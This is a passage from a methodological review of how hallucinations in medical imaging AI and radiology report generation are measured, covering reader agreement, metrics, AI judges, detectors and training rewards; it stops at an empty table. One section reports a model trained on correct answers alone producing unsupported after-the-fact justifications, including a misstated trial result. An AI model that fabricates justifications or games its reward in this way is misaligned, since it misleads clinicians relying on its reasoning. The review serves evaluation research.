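Kim developed a way to plant false structures in brain scans partly because of doubts about expert labels. When two experts marked the hallucinated patches in 50 images, their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.30, below the 0.60 that Kim treats as the accepted minimum. Kim concludes that locating hallucinations by eye is subjective and ambiguous.

Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is calculated as

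κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the readers agree. The chance agreement, *p*ₑ, is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same overall rate of "yes" answers but gave them without regard to the image. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

An invented example with 100 patches gives the same value that Kim reports.

| | Reader B marks the patch | Reader B does not | Total |
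|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A marks the patch | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Reader A does not | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

Both readers marked 30 of the 100 patches and both left 35 unmarked, so their observed agreement, *p*ₒ, is 0.65. By chance they would both mark 0.50 × 0.45 of the patches and both leave 0.50 × 0.55 unmarked, so their expected agreement, *p*ₑ, is 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.65 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.30. Of the 65 patches that at least one reader marked, fewer than half were marked by both.

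Kim does not say which 50 images the experts marked. The paper uses brain scans, photographs of industrial parts and everyday photographs, so the marked images may not have been clinical. It also doesn't report the raw agreement, how many patches each expert marked, or whether they could see the originals. Marking patches is also a demanding test, because two experts who notice the same false fold in the brain but outline it differently will disagree on the patches around its edge. The figure is a reason for caution about marking exact locations, but it doesn't show how often radiologists would agree that a scan contains a hallucination.

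### Why image-quality scores do not settle the matter

An automatic score would avoid disagreements between readers, but the usual ones measure similarity between images rather than hallucination. Kim tested three common scores on brain tumour scans and industrial photographs. PSNR compares images pixel by pixel, SSIM compares local structure, and LPIPS compares features extracted by a neural network. All three rated hallucinated images above slightly blurred but correct ones. A small, sharp false structure changes far fewer pixels than a slight blur, which changes nearly all of them.

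Kim measured how well each score separated images with planted hallucinations from clean ones. The AUC is the probability that a random hallucinated image scores worse than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. When the planted structures contradicted the scanner data, the AUC was 0.51 for LPIPS, 0.59 for PSNR and 0.52 for SSIM. When they fitted the data, it was 0.50 for LPIPS, 0.51 for PSNR and 0.40 for SSIM, which means the hallucinated images tended to get better SSIM scores than the clean ones.

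Kim proposes a new score, SHAFE, which gives the worst patches the most weight. On 300 outputs from real restoration programs, its best version had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.58 for PSNR, although another version also scored only 0.58. The 300 images were labeled by hand, and the paper reports no agreement figure for the labels. A yes-or-no label for a whole image is probably easier to give than a patch-by-patch one, but given the earlier kappa of 0.30, Kim should have measured agreement here too. The planted structures avoid this problem because their locations are known, but they are all in healthy adult brains and may not resemble the false structures that AI adds to scans of sick patients.

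### Why a low kappa can mislead

Kappa also depends on how common hallucinations are. If half the items are hallucinated, two readers who each catch 80% of hallucinated items and correctly pass 95% of sound ones, and whose mistakes are independent, will have a kappa of 0.58. If only 5% are hallucinated, the same readers will have a kappa of 0.33, even though they agree on 89% of items. Kim's kappa of 0.30 could therefore come from reasonably good experts rating items that are rarely hallucinated.

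Two radiologists in *TransXplainRRG* (2026), a study of AI-generated chest X-ray reports, agreed on 92% of cases in a task about report structure, but their kappa was only 0.468, which implies that they would have agreed on about 85% by chance. When they sorted the generated reports by risk, they agreed on 55%, with a kappa of 0.303 and an implied chance agreement of about 35%. In a third task, they agreed on every case and kappa was undefined. This happens when both readers give every case the same label, because chance agreement is then 100% and the formula divides by zero.

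Readers can also see the same problem but differ in how serious it must be before they report it. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (2026) gives an example, though its reviewers were rating published studies rather than scans. One reviewer gave the rating "low" in 33.3% of 126 judgements and another in 61.9%. They agreed on 63.5%, with a kappa of 0.390. Because one gave "low" ratings so much more often, they had to disagree on at least 29% of the judgements, which is most of the 37% on which they differed. Clearer instructions might fix much of this, but would do little for readers who can't see the problem.

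Some studies compare each reader with the majority instead of with another reader, which makes agreement look better because the reader's own vote helps decide the majority. In the *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), radiologists judged whether labels suggested by AI were right. The kappa between individual radiologists and the majority, meaning at least two readers with the same answer, was 0.622. Even three people flipping coins would each match their own majority 75% of the time, for a kappa of 0.5. The radiologists agreed most on hiatal hernia (kappa 0.809), where part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. Most of the disagreement was over airspace opacity, a general term for hazy or white areas in the lung.

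### Plausible to whom

Granstedt and colleagues propose that a hallucination must be plausible. Under this definition, observers will sometimes disagree, because the same error can fool one and not another. They illustrate this with a 2013 survey in which doctors disagreed with about a third of the diagnoses that patients had made using online information, although the patients had found those diagnoses plausible. A radiologist and a patient who label the same AI output differently may therefore both be applying the definition correctly.

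Defining a hallucination as a plausible error also makes it hard for experts to label one. They may not count an error they spot at once, because it was not plausible enough, and they will not mark one that deceives them. One solution is to use two groups of readers. The first group sees the reference scan and decides what is false, and the second sees only the AI image, to test which of those errors go unnoticed.

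Granstedt and colleagues prefer to measure how hallucinations affect a specific task, such as finding lesions. The same distortion can be harmless in one part of an image and cause a misdiagnosis in another. The researchers behind the patch-comparison method, including Kc, who worked on both papers, point out that a study of one task reveals little about others because AI hallucinations are varied and hard to predict. A denoising method might preserve small liver lesions well but add a false feature in the bowel, which nobody was asked to check.

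In the DREAM report on nuclear medicine, Xia and colleagues recommend assessing hallucinations by combining comparison with a reference image, statistics across a dataset, performance on clinical tasks, and automatic detectors. For human readers, they describe a five-point scale from 5 (no detectable hallucinations and high diagnostic quality) to 1 (severe hallucinations that make the image unsuitable for clinical use). Because a single score gives little detail, they suggest that readers also draw a box around each hallucination and describe it briefly.

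A reader who is completely deceived would give the image a 5, so the top score can include both clean images and the most dangerous ones. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that even experts may be misled without a reference scan. Kim's results fit this concern: two experts tried to tell brain images with planted hallucinations from ordinary AI reconstructions and were right only 50.5% of the time. However, the ordinary reconstructions came from the same kind of generative model and may have contained unplanted hallucinations, which weakens this evidence.

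The DREAM report also suggests that readers outline lesions on both the AI image and the reference, so that a false lesion shows up as a mismatch. A missed lesion would also show up as a mismatch, although the report's definition of hallucination excludes omissions. Readers may outline the same lesion slightly differently each time, so a study should have them outline some images twice to measure that variation.

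When no reference exists, Xia and colleagues suggest using disagreement between readers, or between one reader's repeated readings, as an extra sign of a possible hallucination. This could direct attention to doubtful areas, but it would miss any false structure that convinces every reader.

### Checking PET/CT statements step by step

For statements about real scans, researchers can avoid some of these disputes by writing the false statements themselves. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) did this in *Med-StepBench* with 12,500 cancer scans from a Vietnamese hospital, each combining PET with CT, which shows anatomy. The team split the reading of a scan into four steps and took true statements for each step from the patient's report, and clinicians verified these statements. The team then made false versions by changing one kind of detail. Licensed physicians also checked ChatGPT's translation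 from Vietnamese to English.

AI models labelled each statement true or false according to whether it matched the scan. The table gives their F1 scores in English without extra background information. F1 combines precision, the share of "false" labels that were right, with recall, the share of false statements that the model labelled false.

| Step | How a statement became false | Image–statement pairs | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLaVA-Med |
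|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | It named an organ from another part of the body | 981,250 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Lesions | It claimed a different abnormality or denied a real one | 14,751 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Features | It gave the wrong size, tracer uptake or other detail | 9,834 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Diagnosis | It named a disease that the report did not support | 6,012 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.42 |

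The general models recognised anatomy almost perfectly and did much worse on everything else. The anatomy step supplies 97% of the million pairs, so a single score for the whole set would hide the weaker results.

The later scores are even weaker than they look, because a program that called every statement false would get an F1 of 0.67. Half the statements about features and diagnoses are false, so its precision would be 50% and its recall 100%. LLaVA-Med scored below 0.67 on both steps, and GPT-4o scored only slightly above it. GPT-4o caught 85% of the false statements about features, but its F1 implies that it also rejected about 60% of the true ones.

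In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues added a written rationale to the statements. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 96% of the false statements without a rationale, 74% with one written by clinicians, and 98% with one written by a language model. The researchers conclude that fluent, report-like explanations override the visual evidence. However, the model's precision was 50% without a rationale and 47% with a clinician's. If half of the statements were false here too, the model could barely distinguish true statements from false ones in either case. The clinicians' rationales mainly made it more likely to accept statements, including true ones.

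Each statement has a known label taken from a report, but reports contain errors, which can make a label wrong. The paper does not report how often the clinicians agreed when they verified the statements. Some details may also be impossible to check from the images. For instance, a model may be unable to read an exact tracer uptake from a colour overlay. The models judged statements written by someone else, so their scores do not measure how often they would hallucinate in their own reports.

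### How reader errors distort a claimed improvement

Even small reader errors can create or hide a fall in hallucination. Let *π* be the true share of statements that are hallucinated. Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated statements that readers flag, and specificity is the share of sound statements that they correctly leave alone. Then

observed rate = sensitivity × *π* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *π*).

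Suppose readers with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity check 4,000 statements, of which 5% are hallucinated.

| Situation | Hallucinated statements | Correct flags | False alarms | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 200 | 160 | 190 | 8.75% |
| New system with half as many hallucinations | 100 | 80 | 195 | 6.88% |
| Old system again, but specificity is 97% | 200 | 160 | 114 | 6.85% |

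The new system halves the number of hallucinations, but the observed rate falls by only about a fifth. In the last row, the observed rate falls almost as much with no improvement in the system, because the readers have become slightly less likely to flag correct statements. Their instructions may have changed, or the new output may be better written. Someone who sees only the observed rates can't tell whether the system has improved or the readers are flagging fewer correct statements.

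When hallucinations are rare, specificity matters most because readers can mistakenly flag so many sound statements. More than half of the 350 flags for the old system are false alarms. Even a system that never hallucinated would have an observed hallucination rate of 5% with these readers.

If researchers know how accurate their readers are, they can reverse the calculation:

*π* = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

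For the old system, this gives (0.0875 − 0.05) ÷ 0.75, or 5%. They can estimate specificity by mixing in statements or images they know to be sound, and sensitivity by planting errors. These estimates need to be precise. With 200 sound statements, a specificity estimate of 95% has a 95% margin of error of about three percentage points either way. An error of that size alone would move the corrected hallucination rate by about four points, more than the improvement in the example.

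A safer approach is to have the same readers judge both systems in random order, without knowing which system produced each output. Their errors still shrink the measured difference between the systems, but a change in their standards is much less likely to create one. Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*, used blind review to compare AI reports with the original radiologists' reports for 600 examinations. Three of nine participating radiologists reviewed each report. The reviewers wanted changes to 20.6% of the AI reports and 15.5% of the originals. Some of those changes would have corrected real errors, and others probably reflected differences of opinion. These figures cover errors and omissions of all kinds, so they are not hallucination rates.

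Studies also need more statements when readers make mistakes. If readers made no mistakes, researchers would need about 900 independent statements from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 2.5% at the usual significance level. With the readers in the example, they would need about 3,200. Statements from the same report are not independent, so the real number would be higher.

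## Automatic metrics and AI judges checked against clinicians

Expert review is slow and expensive, so most studies of generated reports use a program to score them. Researchers use the scores to rank systems, to screen individual reports for human review, or to estimate how often a system hallucinates. Estimating a rate is the hardest of these, because a program that overrates every system by the same amount still ranks them correctly but gets every rate wrong.

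### Four ways to score a report

None of the four metrics described here uses the image. Each compares the generated report with the reference report.

BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures how much wording a generated report shares with a reference report. It separately calculates the share of the generated report's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also appear in the reference, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. A report shorter than the reference scores lower.

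The program CheXbert labels 14 items in a report, such as pleural effusion and pneumothorax (air around the lung), as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. Researchers run it on both reports and often calculate an F1 score from the items marked as present.

RadGraph extracts short phrases, called entities, that name a body part or an observation. It marks each observation as present, uncertain or absent, and links entities with relations such as "located at". The score measures how much the two sets of entities overlap and, in some versions, how much the relations overlap too.

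GREEN uses a language model to list the findings on which the reports match and the errors in the generated one. The model also decides which errors are clinically significant:

GREEN = matched findings ÷ (matched findings + clinically significant errors).

Suppose the reference report reads "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Heart size is normal." A model writes the same report but with "right" instead of "left". Nine of its ten words match, as do seven of nine word pairs, six of eight three-word sequences and five of seven four-word sequences, for a BLEU score of 0.78. CheXbert marks an effusion as present in both reports and ignores the side, so its F1 score is a perfect 1. In RadGraph, seven of eight entities match. GREEN counts two matched findings and one significant error, for a score of 0.67.

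The table adds a correct report in different words: "A small effusion is present on the left. The heart is not enlarged. There is no pneumothorax."

| Metric | Wrong side, same wording | Correct, different wording |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.78 | 0 |
| CheXbert F1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RadGraph F1 (entities only) | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| GREEN | 0.67 | 1.00 |

These are hand calculations, and the GREEN scores assume that its language model evaluates both reports correctly. Only GREEN gives the correct report the higher score. BLEU gives that report zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference.

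All four metrics also depend on the reference being right. If the radiologist had overlooked the effusion, a model that found it would lose points.

### Radiologists' ratings of 970 generated reports

Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026) compared metrics like these with radiologists' judgements in *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*. They took one chest X-ray examination from each of 97 patients in MIMIC-CXR. A 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma generated ten reports on each examination, using the images and the reason for the examination. Two board-certified radiologists then assessed the 970 generated reports and the 97 originals against the images.

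The radiologists used the CLARITY criteria, which cover 12 categories such as pleural effusion, the heart outline and the bones. They decided whether each category was relevant to the case and whether the report was correct, incorrect or missing something in that category. A report is admissible if it is correct in every relevant category. Reporting an effusion on the wrong side would normally make a report inadmissible, but failing to mention a harmless old rib fracture might not.

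39.4% of the generated reports were admissible. The other 60.6% includes reports that left out a relevant finding but invented nothing, so it is not a hallucination rate.

Readers in the CLARITY study also judged 30 of the 97 original reports inadmissible. That is about twice the share of original reports that reviewers wanted to change in the study by Sharma and colleagues, though the two studies used different cases and asked different questions. The CLARITY readers assessed only the "Findings" section of the originals, so a finding mentioned only in the conclusion could have counted as missing. Even if some of the 30 were acceptable, a metric that treats every original as correct will sometimes penalise a model for a correct report.

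To compare the metrics with the ratings, Kontogeorgis and colleagues took the ten reports for each examination, averaged each metric over them, and calculated the share that were admissible. They then computed a rank correlation, which measures how similarly the metric and the ratings order the 97 examinations. The table shows seven of the 14 metric variants they tested.

| Metric | What it compares | Correlation with ratings | 95% confidence interval |
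|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | Matched findings and significant errors | 0.70 | 0.56 to 0.80 |
| RadCliQ-v1 | A combination of other metrics | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.63 |
| BERTScore | Similarity of meaning, from a language model | 0.47 | 0.28 to 0.62 |
| RaTE-Score | Medical entities | 0.40 | 0.21 to 0.57 |
| RadGraph F1 | Entities and relations | 0.37 | 0.18 to 0.54 |
| BLEU | Wording | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.46 |
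| CheXbert F1 | Items marked as present | −0.13 | −0.34 to 0.09 |

Ten of the 14 correlations were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. CheXbert's was not, which matters because earlier work on statistical guarantees used CheXbert to decide which reports were acceptable.

Kontogeorgis and colleagues give two reasons for the CheXbert result. The reference report may be wrong, and the score treats a missed pneumothorax the same as an invented minor bone change. Both problems also affect BLEU, which still correlated positively with the ratings, so they probably don't fully explain the result. The F1 score used here also gives no credit for correctly ruling out a disease. If the only abnormality in the reference is an old rib fracture and the model calls the X-ray normal, the score is zero, even if the readers considered the fracture irrelevant. Scoring the same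 labels in another way might agree better with the ratings.

GREEN's correlation of 0.70 supports its use for finding examinations that a model handles badly. It does not show that GREEN can pick the best of ten reports on the same X-ray, because the analysis averaged those reports together. The study also tested only one model, so it provides no direct evidence that GREEN ranks different models correctly. A rank correlation also cannot validate an absolute rate, since it would be the same if every GREEN score were 0.2 lower.

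The true agreement could be higher or lower than 0.70. Faulty reference reports probably lowered the measured agreement, and repeating the analysis on the 67 examinations with admissible originals would show by how much. But the readers saw the original report while they judged the generated ones. Although they were told not to assume it was correct, it may have brought their judgments closer to the metrics' scores and so raised the measured agreement.

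The 97 examinations were the ones the radiologists finished in the time available, not a random sample of the 293 eligible. All came from one hospital's data, and the paper reports no measure of agreement between the two readers.

### A benchmark that withdrew its hallucination claim

How researchers turn text into labels can change a result as much as the choice of metric. In *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*, Kozłowski (2026) re-examined his earlier project, which had compared two prompts, A and B, in five model families on 30 chest X-ray examinations. The project had claimed that prompt B reduced hallucinations. A language model had labelled the generated reports, and a program had compared these labels with those taken from the original reports.

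Nobody had checked the findings against the images or tested the language model's labels against human ones. A disagreement could mean that the model had invented a finding, that the radiologist had left one out, or that the labelling was wrong. Kozłowski therefore replaced "hallucination" with "automated report-label discordance" and withdrew the claim about prompt B.

The benchmark reduced each pair of labels to right or wrong as follows.

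| Label from the original report | Label from the generated report | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Right |
| Present | Absent, uncertain or not mentioned | Wrong |
| Absent | Present | Wrong |
| Absent | Absent, uncertain or not mentioned | Right |
| Uncertain | Anything | Excluded |

Under these rules, "possible effusion" counts as no effusion. A prompt that made a model write "possible effusion" instead of "effusion" would therefore remove false positives without improving how the model reads X-rays. When Kozłowski counted uncertain findings as present, the difference between prompts A and B reversed direction for one family of models.

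Removing the label "No Finding" reversed the direction for another family. This label made up 10 of the 38 positive labels from the original reports, and it means the opposite of the other 13 categories. Including it can also count one mistake twice, because a model that invents an effusion on a normal X-ray gets the effusion label wrong and usually gets "No Finding" wrong too.

With only 38 positive labels, changing a few could easily reverse a small difference, so these results don't show which coding is correct. A claim that hallucination has fallen therefore needs a coding rule fixed in advance and a check that the conclusion holds under other reasonable rules.

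The audit also found errors that a different metric would not fix. All 60 Claude requests labelled A or B had used the same third prompt, so the study never compared the prompts on Claude. The software had shown four X-rays with black and white reversed. Some statistical tests had compared results from different cases, because the program dropped missing values and then matched the rest by position. Correcting the matching error raised the number of significant pairwise differences between conditions from 18 to 20 out of 45, but the comparisons remained invalid.

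This was one small project, and its author did the audit without independent replication, so it doesn't show how common such errors are in other benchmarks.

### When a language model is the judge

A language model can also score answers directly. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* (Prabha, Collaco and colleagues, 2026) compared such a judge with a clinician on 150 text-only questions. Of these, 120 were about recovery after surgery, including 20 emergencies, and 30 were deliberately unrelated to it. The study tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in four forms: unchanged, with further training on postoperative advice, with retrieval (which supplies relevant documents with each question), and with both.

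Gemini 2.5 Pro compared every answer with a reference answer and rated it from 1 to 5 for hallucination and for "faithfulness", which here meant agreement with the reference. One clinician also rated the answers, without knowing which system had written them.

| System | Correlation, faithfulness | Correlation, hallucination | Mean hallucination, judge | Mean hallucination, clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
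| Unchanged | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Further training | 0.88 | 0.73 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Retrieval | 0.82 | 0.80 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.81 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The correlation for faithfulness fell from 0.90 for the unchanged model to 0.73 for the system with both additions. Prabha and colleagues suggest that automated judges may be less reliable on more complex or nuanced answers.

A simpler explanation is that scores varied less for the better systems. The standard deviation of the clinician's faithfulness scores fell from 1.64 for the unchanged model to 0.69 for the combined system. When most answers get a 5, a one-point disagreement changes the ranking much more. If the judge's score were the clinician's score plus a random error of the same typical size for every system, a correlation of 0.90 for the unchanged model would fall to about 0.66 for the combined one. The actual figure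 is higher, at 0.73, so the judge may not have become any less accurate.

The judge is less useful for picking out the worst answers from a good system than from a poor one. Its average hallucination scores stayed within 0.1 of the clinician's, which supports using it to compare the unchanged model with the improved ones. But neither the judge's nor the clinician's hallucination scores differed significantly among the three improved systems.

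Only one clinician took part, and the judge and the systems it scored all came from the Gemini family, so the judge may miss the kinds of errors those systems make. The scores are averages of ratings from 1 to 5, and readers can't tell from an average of 1.2 what share of answers contained a dangerous fabrication.

### False alarms and the effect of reasoning

Some language models are used as detectors, which label each answer as supported or hallucinated. The benefit of having a detector reason before it decides depends on how many false alarms are acceptable. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on six datasets of questions, source texts and answers. Two of the datasets were biomedical, and none used images.

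Lynx-8B, a model trained to detect hallucinations, was right 83.0% of the time with written reasoning and 71.9% without it. At a higher confidence threshold, set to wrongly flag at most 1% of sound answers, it caught 35.4% of hallucinations with reasoning and 46.5% without.

Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning pushed the detectors' confidence towards 0 or 100%, even when they were wrong, so a stricter threshold can't remove the false alarms without also removing many correct ones. But the effect varied between datasets. At the 1% limit, reasoning lowered the share of hallucinations that QwQ-32B caught on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, from 54.0% to 23.6%. On CovidQA, reasoning raised the share from 26.6% to 70.6%, and averaging the scores with and without reasoning raised it further, to 79.2%. At a 5% limit, reasoning gave slightly better average results for both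 detectors.

The choice of threshold matters even more for estimating a hallucination rate. The table applies Lynx-8B's average results to a hypothetical set of 4,000 statements, 200 of which are hallucinated.

| Detector setting | Hallucinations caught | False alarms | Share of statements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning, default threshold | 166 | 657 | 20.6% |
| With reasoning, 1% false alarms | 71 | 38 | 2.7% |
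| Without reasoning, 1% false alarms | 93 | 38 | 3.3% |

The true rate is 5% in every row. A company could report a fall from 20.6% to 2.7% by changing only the detector's threshold. The correction for imperfect human readers also works for detectors, and it gives the true 5% in this example. But experts must check a random sample of flagged and unflagged statements for each new system, because the detector's error rates may change with the style of the output.

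If used for screening, the 1% setting without reasoning would give a clinician 131 statements to check. Of these, 71% would be real hallucinations, but the clinician would not see another 107 hallucinations that the setting missed.

### Checking claims against the image

A detector that uses the image avoids the problem of faulty reference reports. CoEV, the method in *Hallucination Detection and Correction in Medical VLMs via Counter-Evidence Verification* (2026), links each claim to a region of the image and then masks that region. It counts a claim as hallucinated if it is factually wrong or if masking the region makes no difference.

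This definition combines two problems: false claims and claims that did not depend on the evidence. If a model correctly reports a left effusion but the check does not respond when the left lung base is covered, CoEV labels a true statement as a hallucination. The label may still be a useful warning that the claim did not depend on the evidence, but masking can miss redundant evidence, so that warning could also be wrong.

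A rate based on this definition can fall because the model makes fewer false claims or because its true claims respond more to masking. Anyone who uses the method to claim that hallucination has fallen should report the two parts separately. The combined label is less of a problem for screening, because a clinician can check the flagged claim against the image.

### Flagging what the model does not repeat

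Another way to find doubtful statements is to have the model write several reports on the same X-ray and see what changes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation*, compare the original report with each new version. For a whole report, they use GREEN to measure the differences. For a single sentence, they use RadGraph and calculate

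uncertainty = average share of the sentence's entities that are missing from the new reports.

"Small left pleural effusion" contains four entities. If one new report includes all four, a second has "right" instead of "left", and a third includes none of them, the shares of entities missing are 0, 0.25 and 1. The uncertainty is their average, 0.42.

For the radiology model RaDialog, rejecting the 20% of reports with the highest uncertainty raised the factuality scores of the rest by 10%. The sentence with the highest uncertainty was the least accurate in its report 82.9% of the time. Picking at random from a five-sentence report would find the least accurate sentence 20% of the time, so the method could help a radiologist decide what to check first.

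But "least accurate" means the sentence had the lowest RadGraph score against the reference report. RadGraph therefore helped both to flag the sentences and to judge whether the flags were right, so an error in identifying an entity could affect both steps. In a stronger test, radiologists would check flagged and unflagged sentences against the image without knowing which had been flagged.

The model writes the same reports with or without rejection, so the higher scores after rejection also don't mean that it hallucinates less. Someone else has to report the rejected fifth of the cases. A hallucination rate for the remaining reports therefore needs to be given with the share rejected.

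The method also can't catch an error that the model repeats every time. In Vohra's tests, GPT-5.4 repeated its invented sarcoidosis diagnosis so often that the diagnosis would look fairly certain by this measure.

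## What benchmark gains show about methods that reduce hallucination

The evidence that a method reduces hallucination is usually a benchmark score that fell after researchers applied the method. The score can fall because the model makes fewer false statements, but also because it makes fewer statements overall, adds more citations or declines to answer. CORAL's score, for example, improved partly because the model changed its answers less often. A model trained to improve on a measure will also tend to score better on it, regardless of how the rest of its output changes.

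### Rewarding answers and rewarding evidence

*MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) trains a text-only system that looks up evidence before it answers medical questions. The system uses Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model. It searches clinical guidelines, a medical knowledge graph and PubMed abstracts, writes a short summary in which each claim should cite a retrieved passage, and then answers.

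The study compared three versions. The first learned by imitating about 38,000 worked examples from stronger models, filtered for correct answers and supported claims. The other two then went through reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded responses more likely. One was rewarded only for correct answers, and the other also had to support its claims.

| Version | Accuracy | Fabricated claims | Overlap with physicians' claims (F1) |
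|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
| Reward for correct answers alone | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 |
| Reward tied to evidence | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 |

Accuracy is the average over four sets of medical questions, and the other two columns are based on 800 questions drawn from those sets. Rewarding the model only for correct answers improved its answers but made its justifications worse. Chen and colleagues explain that the model had often learned the answer in training, so it could recall the answer and add a justification afterwards.

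In one example, this version recommended a suitable drug for a man with diabetes and heart disease, but wrote that a trial had found 38% fewer major cardiovascular events. The trial had found 38% fewer cardiovascular deaths and only 14% fewer major events.

GPT-5.5 rated the answers from 0 to 5 on five qualities. After training on correct answers alone, the mean rating rose from 3.42 to 3.65, with gains in correctness, relevance and consistency. But the rating for factual support fell from 3.25 to 2.82, a drop that the mean alone would have hidden.

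The reward tied to evidence is roughly

reward = correct answer × gate + 0.5 × support,

plus smaller terms for relevant and economical searching. A checking program estimates how likely it is that a cited passage implies the claim. If every claim scores above 0.7, the gate is 1 and the support is the average score. If any claim falls short, the gate is 0 and the support is −0.5.

Without the smaller terms, the reward for a correct answer with three claims that each score 0.9 is 1 + 0.45, or 1.45. If one of those claims scores 0.6 instead, the reward drops to −0.25. A wrong answer with three well-supported claims gets 0.45, so training rewards it more than a correct answer with one unsupported claim. The gate seems to reduce fabrication, which rose to 12.8% when Chen and colleagues removed the gate but kept the support term.

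### What counted as fabricated, and who counted

A claim counts as fabricated if it has no citation or if none of its citations implies it, even if it is true. In the diabetes example, two of the three claims counted as fabricated because they had no citation. One was the misreported trial result. The other was about the level of kidney function at which patients can still take the drug, and it broadly matched the official label for patients who take it to lower their heart risk. The fall from 31.8% to 4.7% therefore doesn't mean that false statements fell by 85%.

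A small language model, DeBERTa, checked claims for the reward during training, while GPT-5.5 judged them in the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro, as a second judge, gave similar rates of 32.5% and 5.2%. The model is therefore unlikely to have merely learned the quirks of one checker. But the reward and the test both required each claim to follow from its own citation, so the test mainly shows that the model learned this rule.

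The overlap with physicians' claims is a more independent measure, because three physicians listed the claims a good evidence summary should contain. Safety scores on 1,000 patient consultations were also higher with the reward tied to evidence (64.5) than with the reward for correct answers alone (51.3). GPT-5.5 graded both of these measures too.

Two physicians also checked 300 cited claims, half from each reinforcement-trained version, and judged 29.9% and 5.2% of them unsupported. It is puzzling that these rates are so close to the automated ones, because the sample left out uncited claims and deliberately included extra claims that the judge had flagged. Also, 5.2% of 150 claims is not a whole number. The physicians' agreement with GPT-5.5 on individual claims (91.3%, with a kappa of 0.82) is better evidence that the judge is reliable.

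### Evidence that supports an answer without producing it

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they measure grounding and not "causal faithfulness", by which they mean whether the evidence influenced the decision. A model could choose an answer from memory, search for passages that agree with it and cite them accurately. Its fabrication rate would be zero, but its summary would not describe how it reached the answer.

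One of their experiments does test influence. They replaced the retrieved passages either with passages retrieved for other questions or with a note that the search had found nothing.

| Version | Accuracy, normal evidence | Accuracy, irrelevant evidence | Accuracy, no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.64% | 61.25% | 57.88% |
| Reward for correct answers alone | 74.56% | 69.38% | 67.75% |
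| Reward tied to evidence | 75.12% | 58.50% | 54.63% |

With irrelevant evidence, accuracy fell by 16.6 points for the version trained on evidence and by 5.2 points for the version trained on answers alone. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the first version uses what it retrieves and the second makes little use of it.

The sizes of these falls are uncertain because the table probably compares different sets of questions. According to the paper, all the conditions used the same 800 questions. The accuracies with irrelevant or missing evidence do correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 800, but the normal accuracies don't, and they are identical to the averages over the four full question sets. A large distortion is unlikely because the 800 questions came in equal numbers from those four sets. The direct comparison under irrelevant evidence (58.5% against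 69.4%) doesn't depend on the normal accuracies.

The evidence-trained version was instructed to state when evidence was insufficient, so it may also have lost accuracy by declining to answer some questions when the passages were useless. The experiment shows that the retrieved text affected the answers overall, but not that a particular cited passage affected a particular answer, which a clinician reading the summary would want to know.

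Greater reliance on evidence also has a drawback. When the search found nothing, the evidence-trained version was 13 points less accurate than the version trained on answers alone.

The supplied text can also be wrong. *Multi-Model Assurance Analysis* describes a test in which researchers gave six language models 300 simulated patient cases, each containing one invented detail, such as a laboratory test or a medical condition. They counted how often the models elaborated on the false detail. A model that kept strictly to the supplied text could do badly on this test and well on a test of citations, although both results would be called hallucination rates.

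### Clinical-R1 and the choice of unit

Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical-R1*, also tried to train a model towards faithful reasoning, again on text-only exam questions. Their model is based on Qwen2.5-3B and has no retrieval. It writes an analysis in one marked section and a conclusion in another. The reward is

reward = 10 × correct answer + format and cross-reference + 0.5 × consistency.

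The middle term gives 1 point for the required format and another 0.5 if the conclusion refers back to the analysis. The consistency term discourages irrelevant text, such as words in another language. The cross-reference accounts for about 4% of the 12-point maximum. Nothing in the reward checks whether the medical statements in the reasoning are true.

Here too, the reward and the test have different scorers. Fixed rules determine the reward, and two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5, judge the test answers. The models count the accurate, relevant medical claims in each answer, which the paper calls faithfulness, and separately count the hallucinations. Faithfulness in this sense means that an answer agrees with medical knowledge and the details of the case, not that it reflects the process that produced it.

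The table shows the counts for MedQA, the set used for training, and adds an approximate share of claims that were hallucinated:

share = hallucinations ÷ (accurate claims + hallucinations).

| Version | Accuracy | Accurate claims per answer | Hallucinations per answer | Share hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
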